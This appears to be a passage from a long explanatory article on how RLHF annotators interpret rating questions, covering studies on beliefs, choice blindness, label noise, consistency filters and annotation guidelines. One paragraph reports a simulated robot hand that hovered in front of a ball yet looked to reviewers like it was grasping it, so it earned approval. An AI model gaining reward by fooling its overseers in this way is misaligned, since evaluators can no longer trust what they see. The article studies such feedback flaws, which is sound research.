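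The researchers asked trainees how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). People trained in partial return averaged 4.2, and people trained in regret averaged 6.3. The partial return group therefore often followed a rule they disagreed with, which suggests that they kept their own opinions and did as the researchers asked. Their labels could still be good measurements of partial return, but a developer should not present them as a record of which driving people preferred.

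A further test could use complete journeys. When two journeys have the same start and both reach an end, partial return and regret always rank them the same way, provided the outcomes don't depend on chance. Training someone to use one rule instead of the other should therefore not change their choices between complete journeys. If it did, the training would have changed something besides the rule, for example by making people care more about petrol.

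### What people think the agent can do

Regret also depends on the assumption that the van will drive perfectly after the segment, since V is the best total still obtainable. A person watching may doubt that. In the earlier example, V was 10 at the end of van A's segment. Suppose the road ahead runs along a cliff and an annotator expects this van to earn only 1 point from there. A's expected total is then −2 + 1 = −1. If the annotator still expects 3 points after B's segment, B's expected total is −1 + 3 = 2. An annotator with the same goals as before now prefers B because they trust the driver less.

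In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect labels. They told participants that their choices would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

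People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the person who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person is. The researchers call this a small effect.

The study recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, using only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Neither group that watched a video differed significantly from the group that watched none, so we can't tell which video changed people's choices. Besides lowering people's opinion of the car, the crash may have reminded them that crashes are terrible and so made them value safety more. A video of a different car crashing could help separate these explanations, because it would be just as frightening but give less information about the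 car in the study.

It isn't clear that annotators should ignore what they think of the driver. If a car will never learn to drive well beside a cliff, labels that favour the cliff road could teach it to take a dangerous route. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this with agents that sometimes moved at random. For the most erratic agent, which did so half the time, training worked best when the simulated annotator knew how erratic it was. But an accurate belief didn't always produce the most useful labels. For an agent that moved at random only 10% of the time, labels from an annotator who assumed it had perfect control gave an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 when the annotator had the correct belief.

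People may also choose a label to teach the system something. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which people who knew they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it a norm. Such a person answers "What should the system learn from this?" instead of "Which do you prefer?", and the answers can differ.

### What people think about the environment

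A person may know exactly what the agent can do and still be wrong about its environment. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) describe feedback as a combination of people's goals and their beliefs about how the environment works. They tested this with 211 people, mostly university students, who helped a character called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across a field full of holes.

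The goal was the same for everyone, but the researchers told half the participants that the ground was stable and the other half that Elfie could slip into a hole if she walked beside one. They never showed her walking the route, so participants could not correct their beliefs by watching what happened.

In the researchers' model of the game, a player loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, a player on a tile next to a hole has a one-in-three chance of slipping into it. A short cut that crosses one such tile and saves four steps gains 4 points on stable ground, but on slippery ground it also carries an expected loss of about 33. Someone who believes the ground is slippery will take the longer route, and an algorithm that assumes the ground is stable may infer that they prefer longer routes.

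The instructions shifted people's feedback in this direction, and the effect was similar whether participants chose between two routes, dragged a route to correct it, or placed obstacles to stop Elfie and make her plan again. A developer therefore can't count on avoiding the problem by collecting corrections instead of preference labels.

Before giving feedback, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much of the instructions' effect came from a change in belief. Their estimates imply that belief accounted for about 56% of the effect among people whose maps showed grass and 33% among people whose maps showed ice. Some of the remaining effect may also have come from changes in belief that a single rating didn't capture.

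But some participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, but one set of instructions began with "BE CAREFUL!" and the other with "Relax", which sound a lot like advice. The random assignment shows that the instructions changed the feedback. The evidence about how they changed it is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign people's beliefs, and people who rate the danger as high may simply be more cautious.

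### Changing the model instead

When people's answers don't fit an algorithm's assumption, developers can change either how people answer or what the algorithm assumes. The control groups in the delivery and spaceship games allow a rough comparison of these options for partial return and regret. Their choices matched regret between 7 and 15 percentage points more often than they matched partial return, so switching to a regret model would improve the fit by that much without retraining anyone. Asking about "immediate outcomes" raised agreement with partial return to 65.2%, still below the 69.9% agreement with regret when people answered the ordinary question.

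Training did better than either, with about 75% agreement for both rules in the original game. It may be worthwhile when a developer needs many labels from the same people, or when the regret model takes too much computation. The regret model also requires people to recognise good behaviour. People who lack the expertise to do that may find it easier to judge what happened within the segment.

No single formula will fit everyone, though, because annotators may use different rules or switch between them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that even a perfect description of how people choose might not be the best basis for an algorithm, because another kind of judgment could need fewer labels or be easier to learn from.

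The first remedy for mistaken beliefs is to correct them. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. This is sensible when the developer knows the facts and the annotators can understand them, but less helpful when neither can easily check what the system does.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback in light of what people believe they saw, without trying to change those beliefs. In an early case they describe, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, but on video it seemed to be holding it, so people approved. A standard algorithm would reward hovering, but if the developer knew that people believed they had seen a grasp, the algorithm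 could reward grasping instead.

This proposal is theoretical. Even a correct account of people's beliefs may not be enough to determine what they value. Lang and Forré treat feedback as a sum of the features people believe they saw, each weighted by how much people value it. Suppose every clip that seems to show a firm grasp also seems to show an equally quick one. A score of 6 could then mean 6 points for firmness and none for speed, or 3 points for each. The developer needs clips in which people see the features in different proportions. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when people's beliefs about the clips vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

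An incorrect account of people's beliefs could also do harm. A developer who attributes every detour around the holes to a fear of slipping will overrule anyone who prefers the longer walk. Correcting people's beliefs is safer in this respect, because someone who is told the ground is stable can still choose the longer route.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could ask for several kinds of judgment and learn from each with its own formula. Labels based on partial return would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and labels based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. The developer would have to store the question with every label, because the same click on the winning ticket would mean different things under the two formulas.

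## How to find out which question was answered

Storing the question with a label records only what the annotator saw. To learn which question the annotator answered, a researcher needs more evidence, such as an explanation, a second answer or a response to a slightly changed item.

### Why agreement between raters is not enough

Most projects check their data by measuring how often raters agree, but raters who share a bias will also agree. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared the labels that people and language models gave to the same chatbot responses. The models tended to agree with one another more than the people did, which the paper interprets as a possible sign of shared bias rather than better judgment.

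A high percentage may not even show much agreement. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checking the materials for a benchmark gave the same verdict on 97.75% of items in one of the checks, but they approved nearly everything. Two people who each approved 99% of items at random would agree about 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

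The two annotators agreed on 97.75% of items, but chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, so kappa was −0.01. The high agreement is therefore almost no evidence about whether either annotator would have spotted a bad item.

### Asking people to restate the task

The simplest test is to ask people to explain in their own words what they are judging. This can uncover misreadings that the researcher never thought of, such as thinking they should compare 9 with the numbers on the response scale. It is especially useful when the instructions are vague. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked 33 graduate students to rate the "quality" of responses and deliberately left the word undefined, so one student could have rated accuracy and another politeness. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

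A correct restatement of the task shows that someone understood it, but they may still not have done it. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive text could probably have explained what a factual error is.

People who restate the task before rating may think harder about the wording than annotators who aren't asked to restate it. People who restate it afterwards may settle on whichever reading makes their answer look sensible. A researcher can check for the first problem by asking a random half of the annotators to restate the task first, then comparing the two halves' ratings.

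### Asking about particular answers

A researcher can also ask people why they gave a particular answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far to trust their explanations. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After half of the choices, participants saw the chosen response on a new page and were asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, however, the page showed the rejected response, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected.

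Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. They first found it with photographs of faces, where people noticed 13% of swaps as they happened. One of Wu's participants chose a reply that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the swapped reply for its accuracy, although it said Lucifer was a planet.

| What the explanation was about | Share of swaps |
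|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| The response on the page | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of the swaps, people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In over a third, they described the response they had actually chosen, so they seem to have remembered it without reading the new page closely. Of the 111 undetected explanations that were specific enough to trace, 62% matched the real choice. The two kinds of explanation are hard to tell apart. Wu found that explanations given after an undetected swap were as long as genuine ones and took as much time to write.

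The detection rate probably understates how much people noticed. The page showed one response with nothing to compare it with, and nine participants who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. They may have thought it was a technical fault. The experiment also doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since someone can choose for a good reason and forget it a minute later.

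People also don't reliably mention everything that influenced their choice. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position. So an annotator's explanation can suggest what to test, but tone may have affected the choice even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

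### What reversed labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. We can use this experiment to judge how easily a developer would notice wrong labels, but not to estimate how many of the real labels are wrong, because none of the reversals came from the participants.

The smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on held-out pairs when 10% of labels were reversed, and 4.5 points when 30% were reversed. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses had halved by the time 16% of labels were reversed, compared with 33% for the larger model.

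Random label errors can shrink the gap between two items without changing which one ranks higher. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A ahead by ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 points. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time and leads by about 1.05 points. The lead has roughly halved, but A is still ahead, so accuracy barely changes.

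Reversals can do more damage when they aren't random. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the models learned almost nothing useful, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact. This is worrying if people are also most easily swayed on close calls.

Wu then had reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies. As expected, a model trained with half of its labels reversed picked no better than chance, because such labels contain no information. But it gave its picks higher scores when it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the system was improving. Its scores also followed length more closely than those of a model trained on the original labels (a rank correlation of 0.39).

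### Varying something that should not matter

Experiments that vary one feature, as Hosking and colleagues did with assertiveness, don't depend on people knowing their own reasons. But it is hard to find changes that don't affect the target quantity. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent.

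| What both prompts ask about | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of bank executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app and the reactor have different problems, although they look alike in the last column. For the app, people's changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so a large sample would give about the same average with either wording. For the reactor, one person rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0, and the average fell by 15 points. Adding more raters would not fix that drop in the average.

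A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that decision is open to challenge. One reactor prompt mentions increasing reactivity rapidly and ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output. A careful reader might think the first sounds more like sabotage and rate it higher for that reason. The test shows that the wording influenced people's ratings, but we need a separate argument that it shouldn't have.

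In a broader count in the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues report 240 inconsistent ratings among 673 pairs in PluriHarms, treating any difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. But four of the seven prompt pairs behind this figure were not equivalent. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the differences were correct, because the annotator had rated the more harmful prompt higher.

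### Offering a second response

A researcher can test for response substitution by giving people somewhere else to express their opinion, as Gal and Rucker did. For accuracy ratings, the researcher could ask a random half of participants how much they like an answer's tone before asking everyone about its accuracy.

If the effect of tone on accuracy ratings shrinks when people also rate tone, and the tone ratings show that people had feelings about it, some of the original effect was probably response substitution. But the extra question may also have taught people that accuracy excludes tone, or slowed them down. A control group that answers an irrelevant extra question, such as one about the font, would test whether slowing down explains the change. If the effect does not shrink, people are probably not just using the accuracy rating to express their feelings about tone, but they may still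 have misread the question, shown a halo effect or used tone as evidence of accuracy.

The second response can also be "I don't know". Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding this option greatly changed the distribution of answers. Many people who choose it have no settled opinion on the question and would otherwise have given an answer anyway, known as a *non-attitude*. But people with opinions may also choose it to save effort, so it is an imperfect measure of non-attitudes.

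### Repeating the item

The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from asking the same people the same questions more than once. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly correlated from one time to the next. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

Repeating a question helps to distinguish random error from answers to a different question, since people who always misread a question in the same way give stable answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes annotators who rated pairs of AI responses on five-point scales. They agreed fairly well about form (a correlation of 0.69) and less about meaning (0.45). When they saw a pair again with the responses in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. Allowing a one-point difference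 is lenient on a five-point scale, but the result suggests that the annotators disagreed because they held different, steady views.

Unstable answers are harder to interpret. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

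Overall agreement of 68% between two sessions is compatible with very different states of mind. If people lean towards one response in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, two answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they have a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, two answers will match with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. A third session wouldn't help, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both cases. With a fourth session, the predictions differ only slightly, as all four answers would match 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

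Ghafouri and colleagues therefore place answers on a spectrum. At one end, non-attitudes carry no information about what people value. *Constructed preferences*, which people put together on the spot, carry some. Genuine preferences carry the most, though they too can be more or less settled. A fourth category, *measurement artifacts*, covers failures of the task, such as when an annotator didn't read the reply.

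They applied these categories to PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In 44 cases, someone scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another was scoring a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model and gave it 87, then 54. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

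These figures describe only inconsistent answers, so they don't mean that 57% of the scores in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depended heavily on whether the researchers could imagine a reason for a stable preference. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. But they matched only the prompt, the reply and the model, not the earlier conversation. Someone who scored "You're welcome!" at 100 and later at 50 may have been giving an opinion of how the conversation had gone rather than of the reply itself.

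### Does inconsistency justify removing someone?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency makes the overall judgments more lenient and is therefore not just noise.

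PluriHarms grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. It treated a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so "inconsistent" here does not mean that people changed their answers.

This measure can penalise careful judgment, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful. Suppose the privacy and violence themes each contain both harmless and dangerous prompts. Ann rates every harmless prompt 10 and every dangerous one 90. Her ratings vary as much within each theme as they do overall, so her ratio is about 1. Ben rates every privacy prompt 40 and every violence prompt 90, regardless of content. His ratio is a perfect 0, so a developer who filtered by this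 measure would keep his ratings and drop Ann's.

The published figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of two results. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together that makes 28 of 150, or about 18.7%. Li and colleagues had also aimed to make nearly two-thirds of the prompts borderline, so any group that rated 13 points higher would change some verdicts, however consistent it was.

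Even inconsistency on truly repeated items is weak grounds for removing an annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with 20 or more other items in between so that people don't remember their answers. With 20 repeats and a true consistency of 68%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so two equally consistent people could easily score 58% and 78%.

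Removing people who answer repeated questions inconsistently also changes whose opinions count, and it keeps anyone who misreads the question the same way every time. For example, an annotator who always picks the longer response will pass every repeat. Weighting people by consistency has the same problem: *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) gives more weight to people whose answers to 20 repeated scenarios were stable, which would also favour someone who consistently misunderstood the question.

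The case for removing an inconsistent person is much stronger if they also fail items with a clear answer, for example by giving a high score to a reply that only repeats the prompt. Someone who is inconsistent only on close calls may simply have no strong preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by their measures produces better reward models.

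### Comparing ratings with choices

If people have one stable judgment of quality, they should choose the response they rate higher. An early study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), compared ratings from 1 to 7 with choices that allowed "equal". The verdicts from the two formats differed in 59% of 500 comparisons.

Most of these mismatches involved a tie in one format but not the other, which happened in 45% of all comparisons. These results can be consistent, since two responses can both deserve a 6 when one is slightly better. Clear reversals made up 14.2%, but when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

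The ratings and choices seem to have come from different annotators, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided this by having the same 33 students do both tasks on 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. A student's ratings matched their own choices 60% of the time. Two students choosing between the same responses agreed 59% of the time. After correcting for chance, students matched themselves only somewhat better than they matched each other (a kappa of 0.50 against 0.40).

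Rating and choosing may measure different things, as Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest, but the students never did the same task twice, so we don't know how often they would have contradicted themselves without a change of format. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched their own earlier choices only 68% of the time in the same format. A fairer test would have people rate twice and choose twice. If their choices matched their earlier choices much more often than they matched their earlier ratings, the format would be changing the judgment.

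Developers often prefer choices to ratings because they expect choices to be more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement between annotators in both formats, but *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that experts judging paintings agreed more when they chose between two works than when they rated each one. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour, which suggests that comparison helps most when the criterion is vague. But seeing two paintings side by side may also draw everyone's attention to the same obvious difference, which would raise agreement without improving people's judgment of the intended quality.

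The choice of format can also affect which system looks best, and a developer who trains and tests in the same format would not discover this. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to select the best of 64 replies. When people evaluated the results by choosing, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people evaluated them by rating, the model trained on choices improved it by 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.

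### Fitting each person separately

Group averages can hide the fact that people answered different questions, just as averaged curves can be parallel and suggest a rule that no individual follows. To avoid this, researchers can estimate how much weight each person gives to each component. PluriHarms is unusually suitable for this because every annotator rated all 150 prompts, but Li and colleagues described the prompts using 64 features, which leaves only about two ratings per weight. A researcher would do better to pick two or three components in advance and design the items around them.

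People's backgrounds are a poor substitute. In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Even individual weights don't show what people mean by "harmful". Someone who gives illegality a lot of weight may think that "harmful" means illegal, or that breaking the law does harm.

Some people use a strategy that no set of weights describes well. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while talking to a language model. People with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, which seemed to show that people could evaluate the model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and suggested that, on the factual questions, participants may have relied on their own knowledge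 when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

That strategy could produce a high score. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, so they would score 55% alone. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses the model's answer whenever they don't know their own, they score 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 82% without checking any of the model's answers. The researchers wanted to measure how well people judge those answers, but the score would reflect what people already knew and how good the model was.

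In the transcripts, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern did not appear in a second task about long stories that people had no time to read. The strategy would have been little use there because people rarely knew the answer themselves. This evidence is indirect, since hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people used.

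Recording what people believe before they see the model's answer is more informative. Recchia and colleagues did this in their own experiment, in which 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave their initial view, saw the answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Their final answers were 73% to 74% correct, slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer from the model. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". But participants didn't defer blindly, since they moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

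### One pattern, two tests

Suppose 40 annotators rate the harmfulness of the prompt "How do burglars open a locked window quietly?" from 0 to 100. Twenty give about 80 and the other twenty about 20. They may have no settled opinion, they may have read "harmful" differently, or they may have read it the same way and disagree about how harmful the prompt is.

The researcher first repeats the prompt two weeks later, mixed in with many others. If people had been answering at random, about 10 of the 20 high raters would rate it high again. Instead, 18 do, and 17 of the low raters rate it low again. Most annotators evidently had something stable to report, but the repeated ratings don't show what it was.

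The researcher then asks everyone to restate the task. Sixteen of the high raters say they judged how much damage the answer could do, and fifteen of the low raters say they judged whether the person asking seemed to mean harm. These restatements would have been weak evidence without the repeated ratings, because people who had answered at random could have invented an interpretation when asked. Together, the two results suggest that the groups mostly answered different questions, so the researcher should ask about damage and intent separately. If both groups had said they were judging possible damage, the split would have been a real disagreement about the prompt, and a new question would not have removed it.

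## Choosing the question and writing the instructions

Asking separately about damage and intent would show what each group of annotators thought about the burglary prompt, but the researcher would still have to decide what to do with a surprising answer. If someone rates the possible damage at 5 out of 100, the researcher could correct the rating, learn from it or treat it as a vote. The best choice depends on why the researcher asked that person.

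### What annotators are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for annotators. In *extension*, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. In *evidence*, they supply independent information about facts or about what a community believes. In *authority*, they help decide how a system should behave, usually because they are a representative sample of the people it affects.

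Suppose a chatbot explains how to fast for three days. The designers think the reply is harmful, but an annotator marks it as harmless. The table shows how the designers should treat that mark and gives sample wordings from Coyne's paper that suit each role.

| Role | Sample wording | What the unexpected mark means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "What best fits company policy?" | The annotator made a mistake, and the designers can overrule it |
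| Evidence about a fact | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | The designers may be wrong, especially if the annotator is a doctor |
| Evidence about a community | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Some people may not share the designers' view |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | The designers have a reason to allow the reply, even if they still disagree |

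With the wording about the community, annotators have to predict other people's opinions, and they can be wrong. Someone who sees nothing offensive in a joke may still correctly expect most people to be offended. If the annotators are a representative sample, the developer can ask for their own opinions and count them. Asking for predictions makes more sense if the annotators are unusually good at predicting.

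A question such as "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" fits any of these roles, so annotators have to guess. Coyne calls the likely result *fragmentation*, in which some annotators estimate what the company wants while others give their own opinion or their community's. OpenAI's researchers told the annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The researchers wrote elsewhere that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, but an annotator could easily have applied some other standard. Coyne suspects that fragmentation partly explains why annotators often disagree. This is plausible, but Coyne offers no experiment to support it and calls for research on how instructions affect the way annotators approach their task.

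For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. An annotator who took "helpful" to mean "friendly" was therefore not violating the instructions.

The annotators' role also determines which checks make sense. OpenAI's researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That is reasonable if annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment, but it would invalidate a survey of public opinion. Agreement between annotators is also a poor test when the goal is to learn how much people's views differ.

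Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each quality. Designers can decide whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because there is no factual answer and it is their product. A representative group should decide whether the chatbot takes sides in political controversies. Annotators should supply evidence about factual accuracy. Coyne's example is a medication dosage, about which designers know no more than annotators. Ordinary crowdworkers may know no more than the designers, so the developer should look for pharmacists.

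### One standard or many opinions

A developer who wants all annotators to apply the same standard has to write it down. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this *prescriptive* annotation and contrasts it with *descriptive* annotation, which invites annotators to give their own views. A social media company enforcing its hate speech policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

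To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Like Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa (in the last column) corrects agreement for chance, but it works for more than two people.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
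| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who received only the short definition disagreed as much as people who gave their personal views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The definition group had apparently given their personal views too, although the question was about criteria. Changing the question and adding a definition had very little effect here, while the detailed guidelines made a large difference.

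The high agreement shows that people applied the same rule, but not that the rule was a good one.

Both approaches take a lot of work. Whoever writes prescriptive guidelines has to know the subject and decide whose view to adopt. The guidelines can also get very long (Facebook's moderators had 300 pages), and annotators need time to learn and consult them. Descriptive annotation may require dozens or hundreds of people per item to represent a population. The researcher then has to distinguish real differences of opinion from mistakes, and a majority vote discards the variety that the study set out to record.

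Factual accuracy doesn't fully fit either approach. A developer can prescribe how annotators check a claim, but shouldn't prescribe the result. If the guidelines list a drug as safe and a pharmacist knows that it isn't, a developer who wants evidence should want the pharmacist to say so.

### How much the guidelines leave open

Even long guidelines have gaps, and principles can conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *discretion* for annotators' room to decide which output is better. In its example, a user tells a chatbot that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. One reply lists possible causes, including a brain tumour, another tells the user to see a doctor, and a third says the user is certainly healthy. An annotator who puts accuracy first may choose differently from one who wants to reduce the user's anxiety or refer them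 to an expert.

Buyl and colleagues measured discretion in HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset of safety judgments, and concluded that annotators had too much of it and often used it arbitrarily. They compared annotators with judges, who must also weigh conflicting principles. But courts build up precedents that other people can review and correct, while a preference label records only which response the annotator preferred.

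A sensible choice could look arbitrary if the annotator cared about something that the researchers left off their list of principles. And since the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were free to interpret "helpful" and "harmless", they could go against the researchers' principles and still be following their instructions.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label, to show how they used discretion. If two people cite the same guideline but give different labels, the guideline is probably unclear. If they cite different guidelines, the developer may need to say which takes priority. Recording the guideline takes time, though, and people may pick one to justify a label they have already chosen.

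### Whether people follow the instructions

Detailed instructions are useful only if people do the task they describe. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this by showing people two pieces of text with an instruction in between. They chose the texts so that the answer revealed which task a person had performed.

In one item, the first text says that male rabbits are called bucks and female rabbits are called does. The second calls a female rabbit a buck. The instruction is to judge whether the two texts have lots of similar words, and the correct answer is yes. But someone who ignores the instruction and judges whether the first text supports the second should answer no.

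The researchers collected 597 responses from crowdworkers, excluded 93 participants who finished too quickly, and tested each person on a single item before any practice. People generally followed the instruction, even though judging whether one text supports the other might have seemed more natural. For example, everyone asked whether the texts had the same meaning answered that question.

Other participants saw an irrelevant sentence, such as "Single-family zoning is bad", instead of an instruction. Most of them judged whether the first text supported the second, although nobody had asked them to. When the irrelevant sentence was about Middle English, 79% judged this correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

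These results suggest that people follow a clear instruction when they can and fall back on a default task when they have no useful instruction. Annotators asked "Which response is better?" may also fall back on a default, because the question is relevant but very vague. With chatbot responses, one person might judge accuracy by default and another might judge friendliness.

The experiment is less reassuring about difficult judgments, because Webson and colleagues deliberately chose easy, unambiguous texts and paid a bonus for correct answers. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive text also had a clear instruction, but checking facts was much harder than comparing two sentences about rabbits. Webson and colleagues also note that judging whether one text supports another may be an unusually natural default.

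### Saying what to leave out

An instruction to judge accuracy should specify which statements count as factual claims, which sources to check them against and which qualities to disregard. In a study described in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), researchers explicitly told six annotators that correctness was not the criterion. The annotators instead judged which answers to coding questions would better serve a particular kind of user. They compared the answers on seven qualities, including clarity and tone, and then gave an overall preference.

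We can't tell whether the exclusion worked, because there was no comparison group without it. It is also hard to follow, since a program that doesn't run is unlikely to be useful to anyone. An exclusion can also backfire. If told to ignore a confident tone, some annotators may become suspicious of confident answers and mark them down. A developer can test for this by leaving the exclusion out of the instructions for a random half of the annotators.

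Precise wording doesn't guarantee that people will make the judgment they were asked to make. When psychologists asked people to judge the "ratio" or the "difference" between two things, the results fit a theory that people subtract in both cases.

### Using contrast cases

Examples can clarify a distinction that a definition leaves vague. Norman Anderson used the example of people who performed equally well but differed in ability. This shows that performance and ability are separate, so a rating of one should not simply follow the other.

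When people are rating factual accuracy, the instructions could show a correct but hesitant answer next to a wrong but confident one, and explain why the hesitant answer gets the higher mark. They should also include a correct, confident answer and a wrong, hesitant one, because otherwise people may learn to distrust confidence instead of ignoring it.

Webson and colleagues' experiment used contrast cases as a test. In each case, the question the researcher asked and the question people might answer instead have opposite answers. A developer should test annotators on new cases, because they may remember the answers to the examples they have already seen without having understood the distinction.

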